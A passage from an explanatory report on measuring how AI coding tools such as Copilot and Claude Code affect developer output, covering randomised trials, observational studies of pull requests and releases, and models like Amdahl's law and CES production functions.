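Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three trials of this kind in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. All three tested GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023, when it mainly suggested code as people typed. The companies ran the trials to decide how widely to adopt the tool and shared the data with the researchers.

In September 2022, Microsoft emailed invitations to use the tool to a random half of about 1,700 developers, randomising some individually and others by team. In July 2023, the consulting firm Accenture gave access to 61% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia, offered them training, and asked managers to encourage them to use it. The third company, an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer, invited all of its roughly 3,000 developers within about six weeks in autumn 2023. It invited teams in random order, so the comparison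 lasted only until the last teams got access.

The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. Cui and colleagues estimate that using Copilot raised it by 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 6% to 46%. The table shows the estimated effect of using Copilot at each company, with standard errors in brackets.

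| Change among Copilot users | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | +27.4% (12.9) | +17.9% (18.7) | +54.0% (42.6) | +26.1% (10.3) |
| Commits | +18.3% (11.3) | −4.5% (21.9) | No data | +13.6% (10.0) |
| Builds (attempts to compile the code) | +23.2% (14.2) | +92.4% (26.8) | No data | +38.4% (12.6) |
| Share of builds that succeed | −1.3% (4.2) | −17.4% (7.1) | No data | −5.5% (3.6) |

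For pull requests, only Microsoft's interval excludes zero, and only narrowly, at 2% to 53%. Accenture's runs from a 19% fall to a 55% rise, and the manufacturer's is wider. Pull requests are hard to study because they are rare and irregular. Microsoft's developers averaged 0.86 a week before the trial, but completed none in nearly two thirds of weeks. One Microsoft developer completed 892 in a single week, presumably with an automated script.

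Cui and colleagues combined the three results by weighting each one by the inverse of its squared standard error. The combined estimate of 26% mostly reflects Microsoft's result, which gets 64% of the weight even though Microsoft supplied less than a third of the developers. The manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers, but its result gets only 6% of the weight because its teams had different access to the tool for such a short time.

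A fourth trial, also at Accenture, ended when the firm laid off 19,000 employees, including 42% of the participants. Among the 204 developers who remained, the estimated effect on pull requests was a 39% fall, with a standard error of 37 points. Cui and colleagues left the trial out of their main result because, for several months, Microsoft hadn't logged the comparison group's use of Copilot. They report that including it would lower the combined estimate by five points, to 21%. That estimate would still be statistically distinguishable from zero, though it's uncomfortable that one abandoned trial of 204 people can change it that much.

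These percentage gains are also small in absolute terms. At Microsoft, 27% amounts to about one extra pull request every four weeks. At Accenture, where developers completed 0.13 a week before the trial, 18% is about one extra a year.

Completing 26% more pull requests in the same hours is a speedup of 1.26, much smaller than the roughly 2.3 that Peng and colleagues measured in the web server experiment. Cui and colleagues find the smaller effect unsurprising because some coding tasks suit Copilot less well and coding is only part of the job.

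### From an invitation to an effect on users

The 26% applies to people who used Copilot, but the companies randomised only access to it. As with the raffled licences in the first section, the researchers divided the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in use between the groups. If the invited group completes 4% more pull requests, but only a fifth of its members use the tool and nobody in the other group does, the effect on users is 4% divided by 0.2, or 20%.

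The division increases the uncertainty too. If the 4% has a standard error of 4 points, the 20% has a standard error of 20 points, so the evidence is no stronger. The calculation also assumes that the invitation affects output only through the tool. If Accenture's training session and attentive managers made people work harder for a few months, the estimate would include that gain as an effect of Copilot.

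In the months before the comparison groups at Microsoft and Accenture got access, invited developers completed 4.7% more pull requests (standard error 3.6), and the estimated effect on users was 20.2% (standard error 14.4), according to Cui and colleagues' appendix. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. The smaller one would have been more useful to a manager deciding in 2023 whether to hand out optional licences. Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger one may now be the better guide because so many more developers use these tools.

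The two numbers are far apart because few invited developers signed up at first. At Microsoft, only 8.5% did so in the first two weeks. In February 2023, more than five months into the trial, Microsoft sent two reminders, and the share reached 42.5% within two weeks. By April so many developers in the comparison group were asking for Copilot that Microsoft ended the trial early and gave it to them. The trial lasted nearly eight months, but the two groups' use of Copilot differed greatly for only a few weeks.

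Low take-up greatly increases the number of developers a trial needs. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes used earlier for timed tasks, one week of records from about 700 developers per group would reliably detect a 26% gain at Microsoft if everyone in the AI group used the tool. If only a fifth of them used it, the average gain would be about 5%, and the trial would need 25 times as many people, or nearly 18,000 per group. Collecting many weeks of records and comparing each developer with their own past reduces both numbers, but a trial with low take-up still needs far more developers.

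Cui and colleagues gave more weight to weeks in which the groups differed more in their use of Copilot. They also kept the data from after the comparison groups got access, because the difference in use took a long time to disappear. Even in January 2024, 76% of the developers Microsoft had originally invited had tried Copilot, against 64% of the others. Without the weights, the combined estimate for pull requests is 18.7% with a standard error of 15.1, so the headline result is statistically significant only because of the weighting. The method is sensible, and economists had used similar ones before, but the researchers registered the study after the trials had ended, so they were not committed to it in advance.

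The estimate also applies only to developers whom an invitation persuades to use the tool. Cui and colleagues point out that this could raise or lower the estimate. Developers who expected to benefit most may have signed up fastest, or those who answered the email may have written less code and had less to gain.

This design can in principle capture learning, but these trials couldn't show it. Cui and colleagues estimated the effect separately for each developer's first three months with Copilot and for the time after that. Both estimates were about 32%, with standard errors of around 20 percentage points, so they are compatible with rapid learning, no learning or a fading novelty effect. Learning takes time, but companies found it hard to keep the tool from half their staff for long.

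The published abstract reports greater gains for less experienced developers, which is also a stronger claim than the data support. At Microsoft, pull requests rose by 39% among developers with shorter service and by 13% among those with longer service, but a gap that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.21). Commits and builds show the same pattern, but this adds only a little support because the same developers produced all three counts.

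### A three-week trial and a newer tool

*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller randomised trial at Microsoft. The researchers contacted 10,000 engineers and enrolled 228, then randomly divided those who hadn't used Copilot before into a group that got it and a group that agreed to avoid all AI coding tools. For three weeks, participants wrote a short diary entry each day. The researchers compared the company's records from those weeks with those from the six weeks before.

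Copilot had no statistically significant effect on pull requests, code changes or time spent in the code editor. The estimated effect on pull requests was 0.1 (p = 0.9). Over the same three weeks, the new users' average agreement with the statement "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.7 to 3.6 on a five-point scale, and they also came to see the tools as more useful.

The diaries help explain the lack of change in the records. Many of the new users spent days in meetings, planning sessions or on call, and wrote little code. A quarter of the engineers with Copilot said they hadn't used an AI coding tool during the study, and a quarter of the comparison group admitted trying one. Butler and colleagues also cite research on another Microsoft assistant that suggests people need about 11 weeks to notice a benefit. Only 35 people with Copilot and 29 without it followed their instructions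 and finished the study. A trial that small can't distinguish a 26% gain from none, so the result doesn't contradict Cui and colleagues.

Neither study tested a coding agent. The closest evidence on agents from company records comes from Microsoft's rollout in early 2026 of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, two agents that developers run by typing commands. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that people who took up the agents merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). Engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from that.

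Microsoft didn't assign the agents at random, so the researchers had to estimate what the adopters would have done without them. They took active engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January 2026, and a sample of engineers who never used one. They fitted a statistical model to 461 days of earlier records to estimate how the adopters' daily output moved with that of the non-users, then used it to project the adopters' output over the next 115 days. The 24% is the amount by which the adopters' actual output exceeded that projection.

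As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, when nothing had changed, and found an effect of −1.1%. This is good evidence that the model works in ordinary months. The check can't detect something else that changed for the adopters in January, such as a new project with a lot of code to write, which would also have been a reason to try an agent. The adopters were also keen enough to start in the first week, so the 24% may not apply to colleagues who needed persuading.

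Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's output across weeks. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used it on five days or more. But a week without meetings leaves more time both for writing code and for using an agent, so some of this pattern would appear even if agents did not increase output, and the researchers describe it as an association rather than a causal effect.

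Cui and colleagues analysed the Copilot trials using random assignment, and also ran a non-randomised analysis of the same developers. At Microsoft, the randomised analysis gave a 27% gain in pull requests and the non-randomised one gave 8%. At Accenture, the figures were 18% and 53%. The randomised estimates are too noisy to prove the non-randomised ones wrong, but the differences go in opposite directions, so you can't correct non-randomised results by always adjusting them the same way. Microsoft gave Claude Code to selected divisions and individuals first. If it had assigned those early licences at random, it would have had a much stronger study for almost no extra money.

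### What a pull request counts

All of these estimates count every pull request equally. Cui and colleagues defend this by arguing that an organisation's habits keep the typical size fairly stable. They also measured percentage changes within each company, so it doesn't matter that Accenture's pull requests, which change a client's live software, go through more checks than Microsoft's. The argument is reasonable for autocomplete, but it fails if the tool changes what developers put into a pull request.

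A developer could submit the invoice button from the first section as one pull request or as three, with separate ones for the code that builds the file, the button, and the tests. Splitting the work triples the measured output, but customers get the same button. Counting pull requests can also understate output. One engineer told Murphy-Hill and colleagues that an agent had made it possible to take on larger changes than before, and each of those may still count as a single pull request.

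This could explain an odd result in the 2026 study. Engineers merged 25% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI, but only 11% more in weeks with Claude Code, even though developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code for this kind of work. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers may have used the two agents for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI fits better with the way Microsoft works. If engineers gave Claude Code the bigger jobs, counting pull requests would make the more useful tool look worse. Counting lines of code wouldn't solve this problem, because AI can write more lines to do the same thing.

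Some pull requests also add little value. Engineers in the Microsoft survey described using agents to update documentation, write repetitive tests and do other work that they would otherwise have skipped. Those changes are probably worth something, but less than the team's top-priority features. A later section covers how to value work that developers do only because AI has made it easier.

Cui and colleagues checked whether the extra pull requests were of lower quality. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved each pull request rose by about 10%, which is evidence against a large increase in poor code. Reviewers also left 23% more comments, but the standard error was 28 points, so the estimate is too imprecise to tell us much. More worryingly, Copilot users at Accenture ran almost twice as many builds, and a smaller share of the builds succeeded. They may have been accepting suggestions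 and compiling the code to test it, in which case many of the extra builds were added work rather than added output.

Commits are a weaker measure than pull requests because a commit is only a saved step, and some people save far more often than others. In the abandoned Accenture trial, the estimated effect was a 43% rise in commits and a 39% fall in pull requests. Both could be chance, but someone who had recorded only commits would have got the impression that the tool raised output.

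Researchers could respond by using more of the 187 measures that Wittig and colleagues found, but testing more outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. If AI had no effect, a study that tested five unrelated outcomes, about the typical number, at the usual 5% threshold would have a 23% chance of finding at least one significant result. Experimenters should choose one main outcome before the trial and use the others to check their interpretation of it.

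Counting output from records still makes sense despite its flaws. In Wittig and colleagues' review, 71% of results based on developers' perceptions favoured AI, compared with 55% of results based on objective measures. Developers' perceptions can also be inconsistent with one another. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses a survey at the bank BNY Mellon in which 86% of engineers were satisfied with Copilot but around 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and perceived time saved was only 0.34, so a company's decision to keep or cancel the tool could depend on which question it asked.

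Even a perfect count of pull requests wouldn't measure how much software reaches users, because merged changes still have to wait for a release. According to Cui and colleagues, Microsoft's teams update their products continuously, while large hardware manufacturers typically collect changes into planned releases and care more about reliability than speed. At Microsoft, an extra pull request could reach users within days. At a manufacturer that releases four times a year, 26% more pull requests would make each release bigger but no earlier, and if testing limits what a release can include, some of the extra changes would wait for the next one. Demirer and Musolff, who both worked on the Copilot trials, later counted releases as well in a study with Yang and found that releases rose far less than commits.

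## The case for following the work through to release

The case for end-to-end measurement is that the online shop's customers can't download an invoice until the team releases the invoice button, however quickly a developer wrote the code. Researchers should therefore count what teams release.

Measuring output at release also avoids some counting errors. Suppose an agent halves the time needed to write the invoice button, but the code mishandles refunds. A reviewer spends an extra hour on it, and a colleague merges a fix the following week. The fix raises the number of pull requests from one to two without adding a finished feature, and the number of finished features may fall if the reviewer's extra hour delayed other work.

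Releases are a noisy measure, though, because they are rare, many people contribute to each one, and they can come months after the work. Studying them therefore takes records from thousands of developers, and researchers with that much data have rarely been able to choose who uses AI. Three studies from 2026 follow work to release or close to it, but none assigned AI at random, so each relies on an assumption about how adopters would have done without it.

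### From lines of code to releases on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues followed developers' public work on GitHub from lines of code to releases. They dated each developer's adoption of a tool by its first visible trace. For Claude Code, that was the first time the developer saved a CLAUDE.md file, which the agent reads for instructions when it starts. For Copilot's autocomplete and local agent, they used Microsoft's internal records.

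They then matched each adopter to a developer who never adopted any of the tools, had made a similar number of commits in the preceding weeks, and had opened a pull request on the same date (or in the same week) one year earlier. The one-year gap keeps hidden AI users out of the comparison group, since by 2025 a developer with no visible trace of AI might still have been using it privately. However, the estimate for AI can also include the effects of anything else that changed between the two years.

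The researchers divided each person's weekly output by that person's average over the eleven weeks before adoption, then subtracted the same figure for the match. The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Local agents work alongside a developer who supervises them. Remote agents take a task, work alone and return a pull request. Since nobody has output from a remote agent before adopting one, the remote column simply shows the agent's output as a share of the developer's earlier output.

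| Rise in weekly output | Autocomplete (2022) | Local agents (2025) | Remote agents (2025) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

In this study, local agents alone raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. The headline figures of 180% for commits and 30% for releases, in the last column, add up the gains from the different tools. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes the 30% as a comparison with developers who didn't use AI, but the study never followed one group from no AI to all three kinds of tool. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022,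 and the agent figures from people who took up agents in 2025. Adding these figures assumes that each new tool brings the same gain on top of the earlier ones. The sum for releases also leaves out remote agents, which can't publish a release themselves.

To see how much of the gain could come from developers trying new tools during busy spells, the researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software to run the same way on any machine. Commits rose by 23% after developers adopted Docker, far less than the 109% for local agents. Even if the whole Docker increase were bias from the timing of adoption, most of the gain in commits from local agents would remain.

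The study is much stronger evidence that agents increased coding than that they increased releases. Releases rose by 20% after people took up local agents, but they also rose by 12% after people took up Docker. The difference is 8 percentage points with a standard error of about 5, which is compatible with no effect. This probably understates the agents' effect, because Docker may itself help teams release software, and some of the people who took it up in 2025 were presumably using AI too.

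Demirer and colleagues also describe their autocomplete results as consistent with the randomised Copilot trials that Cui and colleagues analysed, but the match is loose. Commits rose by 14% and pull requests by 26% in the trials, compared with 36% and 11% on GitHub. These differences don't show that either study is wrong, because employees of large companies and people with public GitHub projects could easily respond differently. But the comparison is weak support for the matching method.

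### Who released more, and what counted as a release

The percentages in the table are averages of each developer's percentage change, so a developer who makes one commit a week counts as much as one who makes a hundred. If the first goes from 1 commit to 2 and the second from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%.

The largest percentage gains went to developers who had been producing little. The researchers split developers into ten groups by how often they had released software before. Local agents raised releases by 59% in the group that had released least, but releases didn't change in the group that had released most (−0.7%, with a standard error of 2.1). They trimmed extreme values, which may hide some gain among the most prolific developers. Still, the total number of releases probably rose by less than 20%.

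Only about 12% of the adopters of local agents count towards the release figure. The others had released nothing in the weeks before adoption, so their percentage change can't be calculated. The 741% and the 20% therefore describe largely different people. The 20% excludes anyone who published their first piece of software because an agent made it possible.

The results also vary a lot by tool. Releases rose by 29% among people who took up Claude Code and by 38% among those who took up GitHub's remote agent (counting only the effect of the local agents they used alongside it). They rose by about 1% for GitHub's local agent and not at all for OpenAI's Codex. The researchers can't tell whether these differences come from the tools or from the people who chose them.

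Another problem is how the researchers counted releases. For each developer and week, they counted the projects that the developer had worked on in the past twelve weeks and that published at least one release that week, no matter who published it. A developer who uses an agent to send a small fix to a project that releases every week therefore gains a release that would have happened anyway. Adopters of local agents worked on 26% more projects, so this counting method could explain a good part of the 20%.

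The release count can also miss real gains. If a project releases on a fixed schedule and AI doubles the number of features in each release, the count stays the same.

Murat Demirbas, a computer scientist, reviewed the paper on his blog in June 2026 and doubted that software development works like a production line running from lines of code to releases. He pointed out that a single commit routinely changes fifty files and that the work doesn't move neatly from one step to the next. He still found the result useful because it draws attention to the reviewing and coordination that people still have to do at the later steps. His objection applies mainly to the model that Demirer and colleagues fitted to their numbers, which has an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (see the next section). The shrinking gains in the table don't depend on that model.

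### More new apps, but no more use

Even released software may go unused, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new products in four online stores and measured how much use they got in their first three months.

Apple's App Store added roughly 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, then about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. New apps on Google's Play Store fell over a long period to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

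Use of new apps didn't rise with their supply. Each month's new apps together collected no more ratings or downloads than those of earlier months. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

That share makes the picture look worse than it is. When the proportion of apps that find at least a small audience falls from 21% to 14%, the number of such apps stays the same if the total grows by half, and the App Store total roughly doubled. About as many new apps as before, or slightly more, probably reach ten ratings, and the other added apps go almost unnoticed.

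Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or people have only so much time to try new ones. Their conclusion that the extra apps brought users little benefit goes further than the data allow. Someone who builds an app to keep track of the family's recipes may use it every day even though nobody ever rates it. The stores also provide no comparison group, so the main evidence that coding agents caused the increase is that both appeared at about the same time.

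### Firms that adopted at different times

Most commercial software never appears on public GitHub. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied it in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* using data from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data cover about 300 million events, such as commits, meetings and finished tasks, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The figures below come from the version dated 4 August 2026.

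The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared the change in a firm's output after it adopted them with the change over the same period at firms that adopted later or never. For example, if pull requests rose by 30% at the adopters and 10% at the other firms, they would attribute roughly 20 percentage points of the increase to AI.

This works only if the adopters would otherwise have followed the same path as the other firms. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long a firm takes over security checks, legal approval and small pilots, which probably has little to do with how fast it is growing. That argument is reasonable for a delay of a few months, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why some firms started the process early, since a firm about to build a new product has more reason to look for coding tools.

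Assistants, the earlier tools that suggest code or answer questions, had small effects. Lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were statistically significant.

These gains are much smaller than the ones on GitHub, partly because Chen and Stratton counted everyone at a firm as treated once it adopted the tool, including people who never opened it. An intention-to-treat estimate works in much the same way.

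Chen and Stratton measured finished work using Jira, a program in which teams list their tasks. A Jira issue counts as resolved once its code is running in the live product, and a larger entry called an epic covers an entire project or feature. The estimated changes in both counts after firms adopted agents were slightly positive but not significant.

The data still rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished issues. If pull requests rose by 23%, each finished issue took at least about 10% more pull requests than before. Review is part of the explanation. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

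Teams could have been putting more work into each issue, in which case counting issues would miss the gain. To check, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would take to resolve each issue. The average predicted time didn't change after adoption, which is good evidence that the issues weren't getting bigger, though this method could miss extra polish or testing that nobody wrote down.

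Firms could also have kept output steady with fewer engineers, which would be a productivity gain. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in engineering employment, but their estimate doesn't rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. If firms had finished the same number of issues with that many fewer engineers, output per engineer would have risen by 16%, so a moderate gain of this kind is still possible.

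### An order to double pull requests

He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The figures below come from the paper's 2 December 2026 version.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The ratio was 2.31 under the target's measure, which counted only merged pull requests and included engineers' idle months.

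Output barely changed when the order went out. It rose by about 12% when a developer first used an AI tool, and was higher still among developers who went on to produce more code with AI. By April 2026, He and colleagues estimate, these gains together had raised output to about 1.46 times what it would have been without AI. The estimate compares adopters with colleagues in the same month, so it leaves out anything that affected everyone.

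The rest of the rise to 2.09 came mostly in early 2026 and reached all developers at once. AI may have caused that too, since better models and automated reviewers became available to everyone at the same time. He and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on the company lies between about 1.5 and 2.09 times, and that they can't narrow the range further with their data.

Even the lower figure is uncertain. Two stricter methods compare adopters only with colleagues who weren't yet using AI, and few such colleagues were left by early 2026. These methods put the average gain at about 14% and 18%, and neither result is significant at the usual 5% level. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but the link between accumulated use and output is partly circular. A productive developer who uses AI will build up more AI-written code, so the most productive people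 may have become the heaviest users.

People mostly didn't split their work into smaller pieces, although a public target gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in the number of pull requests. Bug-fix pull requests increased the most, to 2.6 times the earlier number, compared with 2.1 times for new features. The researchers didn't have the company's issue lists, so they can't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old bugs or new ones in AI-written code. If the fixes repaired new bugs, some of the extra output would be like the invoice fix in the example above.

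Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold over the same period, so the company was spending more than ten times as much on the tool per pull request.

Reviewers had to deal with the result. The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by having people review less:

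| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author. They didn't go through more rounds of correction, which suggests that reviewers spent longer on them or had less time to return to them.

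He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These crude checks would miss code that works but is hard to maintain.

The looser review makes the main result harder to interpret. In early 2025, a person had usually read a pull request before it was merged. By April 2026, nearly a third of merged pull requests had no human review. The company met its target partly by changing its requirements for merging. The records also end at the merge, so they don't show whether customers got twice as many features, or any more than before.

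He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects. In code from before 2022, adopting AI raised output by only an estimated 12%, which could easily be due to chance.

### Randomising AI and counting releases

None of the randomised trials described so far counted releases. A field experiment called *Mapping AI into Production* comes closer to the end of the process. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, in *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, describes it as a study of whole firms' performance. But the experiment is about whether firms know where to use AI, not how much more software a coding tool helps a team release.

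A randomised trial of releases would be hard to run because it would need so many developers. Before adopting agents, the developers in Demirer and colleagues' study averaged 5.8 commits a week, with a standard deviation of 21, and 0.39 releases, with a standard deviation of 4.5. By the earlier rule of thumb, a trial would need roughly 180 developers per group to detect the 109% rise in commits, and more than 50,000 per group to detect a 20% rise in releases.

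Comparing each developer with their own past, as Demirer and colleagues did, would greatly reduce the number of developers needed. Judging by the precision they achieved, roughly 2,000 per group would be enough. But the developers would all have to be people who already release software regularly, and the experimenter would have to follow them for about half a year while the comparison group worked without AI. Developers on the same team also share releases, so the experimenter would have to randomise whole teams, which would raise the number again.

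## How far a speedup in coding raises the whole

Researchers could avoid a trial that large if they could calculate the effect on the whole workflow from the effect on coding alone. The calculation is simple, but the result depends on how much extra code can make up for a shortage of planning, review and other work, and researchers disagree about that.

### Amdahl's law

In the first section's example, a change took 10 hours of labour, 4 of them coding, and AI halved the coding time. Let p be the share of the original time that went into the phase AI speeds up (0.4), and s the speedup of that phase (2). If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the other phases still take 1 − p, and the faster phase now takes p/s. Dividing the old time by the new gives the speedup of the whole:

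speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example, the formula gives 1 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 1.25, the figure for everyone's labour in the earlier table. Computer scientists call it Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time.

However fast the coding gets, the other 6 hours remain, so the whole can't speed up by more than 1/(1 − p), or 1.67. That ceiling depends heavily on what counts as the whole:

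| The whole | Share spent coding | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Start of work to release (40 hours in the example) | 10% | 1.11 |
| A week at Microsoft, counting only new features as coding | 11% | 1.12 |
| A week at SAP, by its developers' own estimates | 29% | 1.41 |
| All labour on the example change | 40% | 1.67 |

These ceilings apply to a tool that speeds up only coding. For a tool that affects several phases, the denominator is found by dividing each phase's share by that phase's speedup and adding the results. If an agent also cuts testing in the example from 2 hours to 1, the change takes 7 hours and the speedup is 1.43. The ceiling rises to 2.5, because planning and review are the only phases the agent doesn't speed up. A phase that gets slower has a speedup below 1 and lowers the overall speedup.

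This arithmetic covers only one change. Using it to forecast a team's output requires two more assumptions. The first is that the saved hours are useful elsewhere, so an author who saves two hours takes on some of the reviewing or planning for the next change. The second is that the next change needs coding and other work in the same proportions.

### When the mix of work can change

The proportions of planning, coding and review may well shift once coding becomes much faster. Suppose the online shop doesn't know whether its customers want a download button or a monthly email with their invoices attached. When coding was slow, it made sense to spend two hours asking them. If an agent can write either version in minutes, the team can build both and see which one customers use, so extra coding replaces some planning. Review is harder to replace, at least where a colleague has to read each change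 before the team merges it, because writing more code doesn't reduce the amount they have to read.

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If AI cuts the hours needed to produce a unit of code by 1%, a team uses about σ% more code for each unit of other work. At σ = 0, the ratio of code to other work stays fixed. At σ = 1, doubling coding speed leads the team to use twice as much code per unit of other work, and at σ = 2, four times as much.

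The usual way to turn this into a forecast is a production function, a formula that gives the amount of output from the amounts of each input. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses the standard version with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) in a note of July 2026:

Y = [β × C^ρ + (1 − β) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, C is the amount of code and N is the amount of everything else. β is the share of time that people spent coding before AI. If AI multiplies the code written per hour by g, and people then move their hours to wherever they add the most output, the uplift in output is

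U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

With σ = 0, both exponents are −1 and the formula becomes 1 / (β/g + (1 − β)), which is Amdahl's law. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but its value approaches g^β as σ approaches 1. Economists call this case Cobb–Douglas, and in it people spend the same share of their time coding as before.

The table shows the uplift for the example's β of 0.4.

| Elasticity σ | Coding twice as fast (g = 2) | Coding ten times as fast (g = 10) | Coding takes no time |
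|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.70 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 2.51 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.40 | 4.60 | No limit |

For small speedups, the assumption about σ hardly matters. Google's 21% time saving is a speedup of about 1.27, which would raise output by 9% at σ = 0 and by 11% at σ = 2. Uncertainty about β matters more, because the survey estimates in the first section differ widely. So for autocomplete, a researcher can use Amdahl's law and focus on finding out how people divide their time.

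The effect of a large coding speedup on output depends mainly on σ. Depending on its value, a tenfold gain in coding speed might raise output by about half or more than quadruple it. Agents that write whole features could plausibly give some teams speedups this large, so evidence about σ matters.

### How Demirer and colleagues arrive at 0.25

The elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues report comes from the way gains shrink between lines of code and releases. They model software as a chain of six steps: lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. At each step after the first, the output of the step before combines with the human effort that the step needs, such as checking, coordinating and deciding. If output at one step rises by a factor A, output at the next rises by a factor of

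[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ is the weight of the earlier step's output: for small changes, 1% more of it raises the next step's output by θ%. The elasticity σ is now between that output and the human effort added to it.

They estimated both numbers from the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete acts only on the first step. Agents also help with later steps, which would mix the effects. Starting from the 228% rise in lines of code, they searched for the one pair of values for θ and σ that best reproduced the gains at the other five steps. θ controls how quickly the gains fade, and σ controls at which steps they fade. With a low σ, most of the loss comes at the first step after the gain, and later steps lose much less. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25.

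| Step | Measured gain | Fit with σ = 0.25, θ = 0.75 | Fit with σ = 1, θ = 0.65, starting from files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | Starting point | Left out |
| Files | 51% | 54% | Starting point |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 31% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 12% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 8% |

An elasticity of 0.25 fits well, but nearly all the evidence for it is the steep drop between lines and files. The last column shows that an elasticity of 1 fits about as well when we start from files instead of lines. Part of the drop could just reflect wordier code. Demirer and colleagues reply that wordiness isn't a concern for autocomplete because the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. This reduces the concern, but a developer in a hurry can still accept a wordy suggestion. Demirer and colleagues call the estimate suggestive and don't present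 it as the true production function.

The fitted values also underpredict the gains from agents. Applied to the 741% rise in lines that followed adoption of local agents, they predict gains of about 32% in commits and 20% in pull requests, roughly a third of what the researchers measured. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to agents helping directly with files, commits and pull requests. That is plausible, but it means that the agent data can't be used to test the value of 0.25.

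The model by Demirer and colleagues predicts a smaller gain than Amdahl's law, even though its elasticity is higher. With θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, whereas Amdahl's law allows 67% in the example. The gain is smaller because the model holds human effort at every later step fixed, so developers who write code faster don't spend the saved hours on review or release work. Demirer and colleagues fix effort because the version in which developers rearrange their time has no neat solution. Putting 0.25 into the uplift formula assumes instead that people move their time freely, so the row for 0.25 in the earlier table is not a forecast from the GitHub study.

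### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Kwa starts from a much larger gain: Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He estimates how much this raised "serial researcher uplift", which is X if AI is as useful as making every researcher X times faster at everything. He assumes that AI helped only with coding, and that researchers used to spend half their time coding (β = 0.5), roughly the median of what the people he asked thought reasonable. With σ = 1, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

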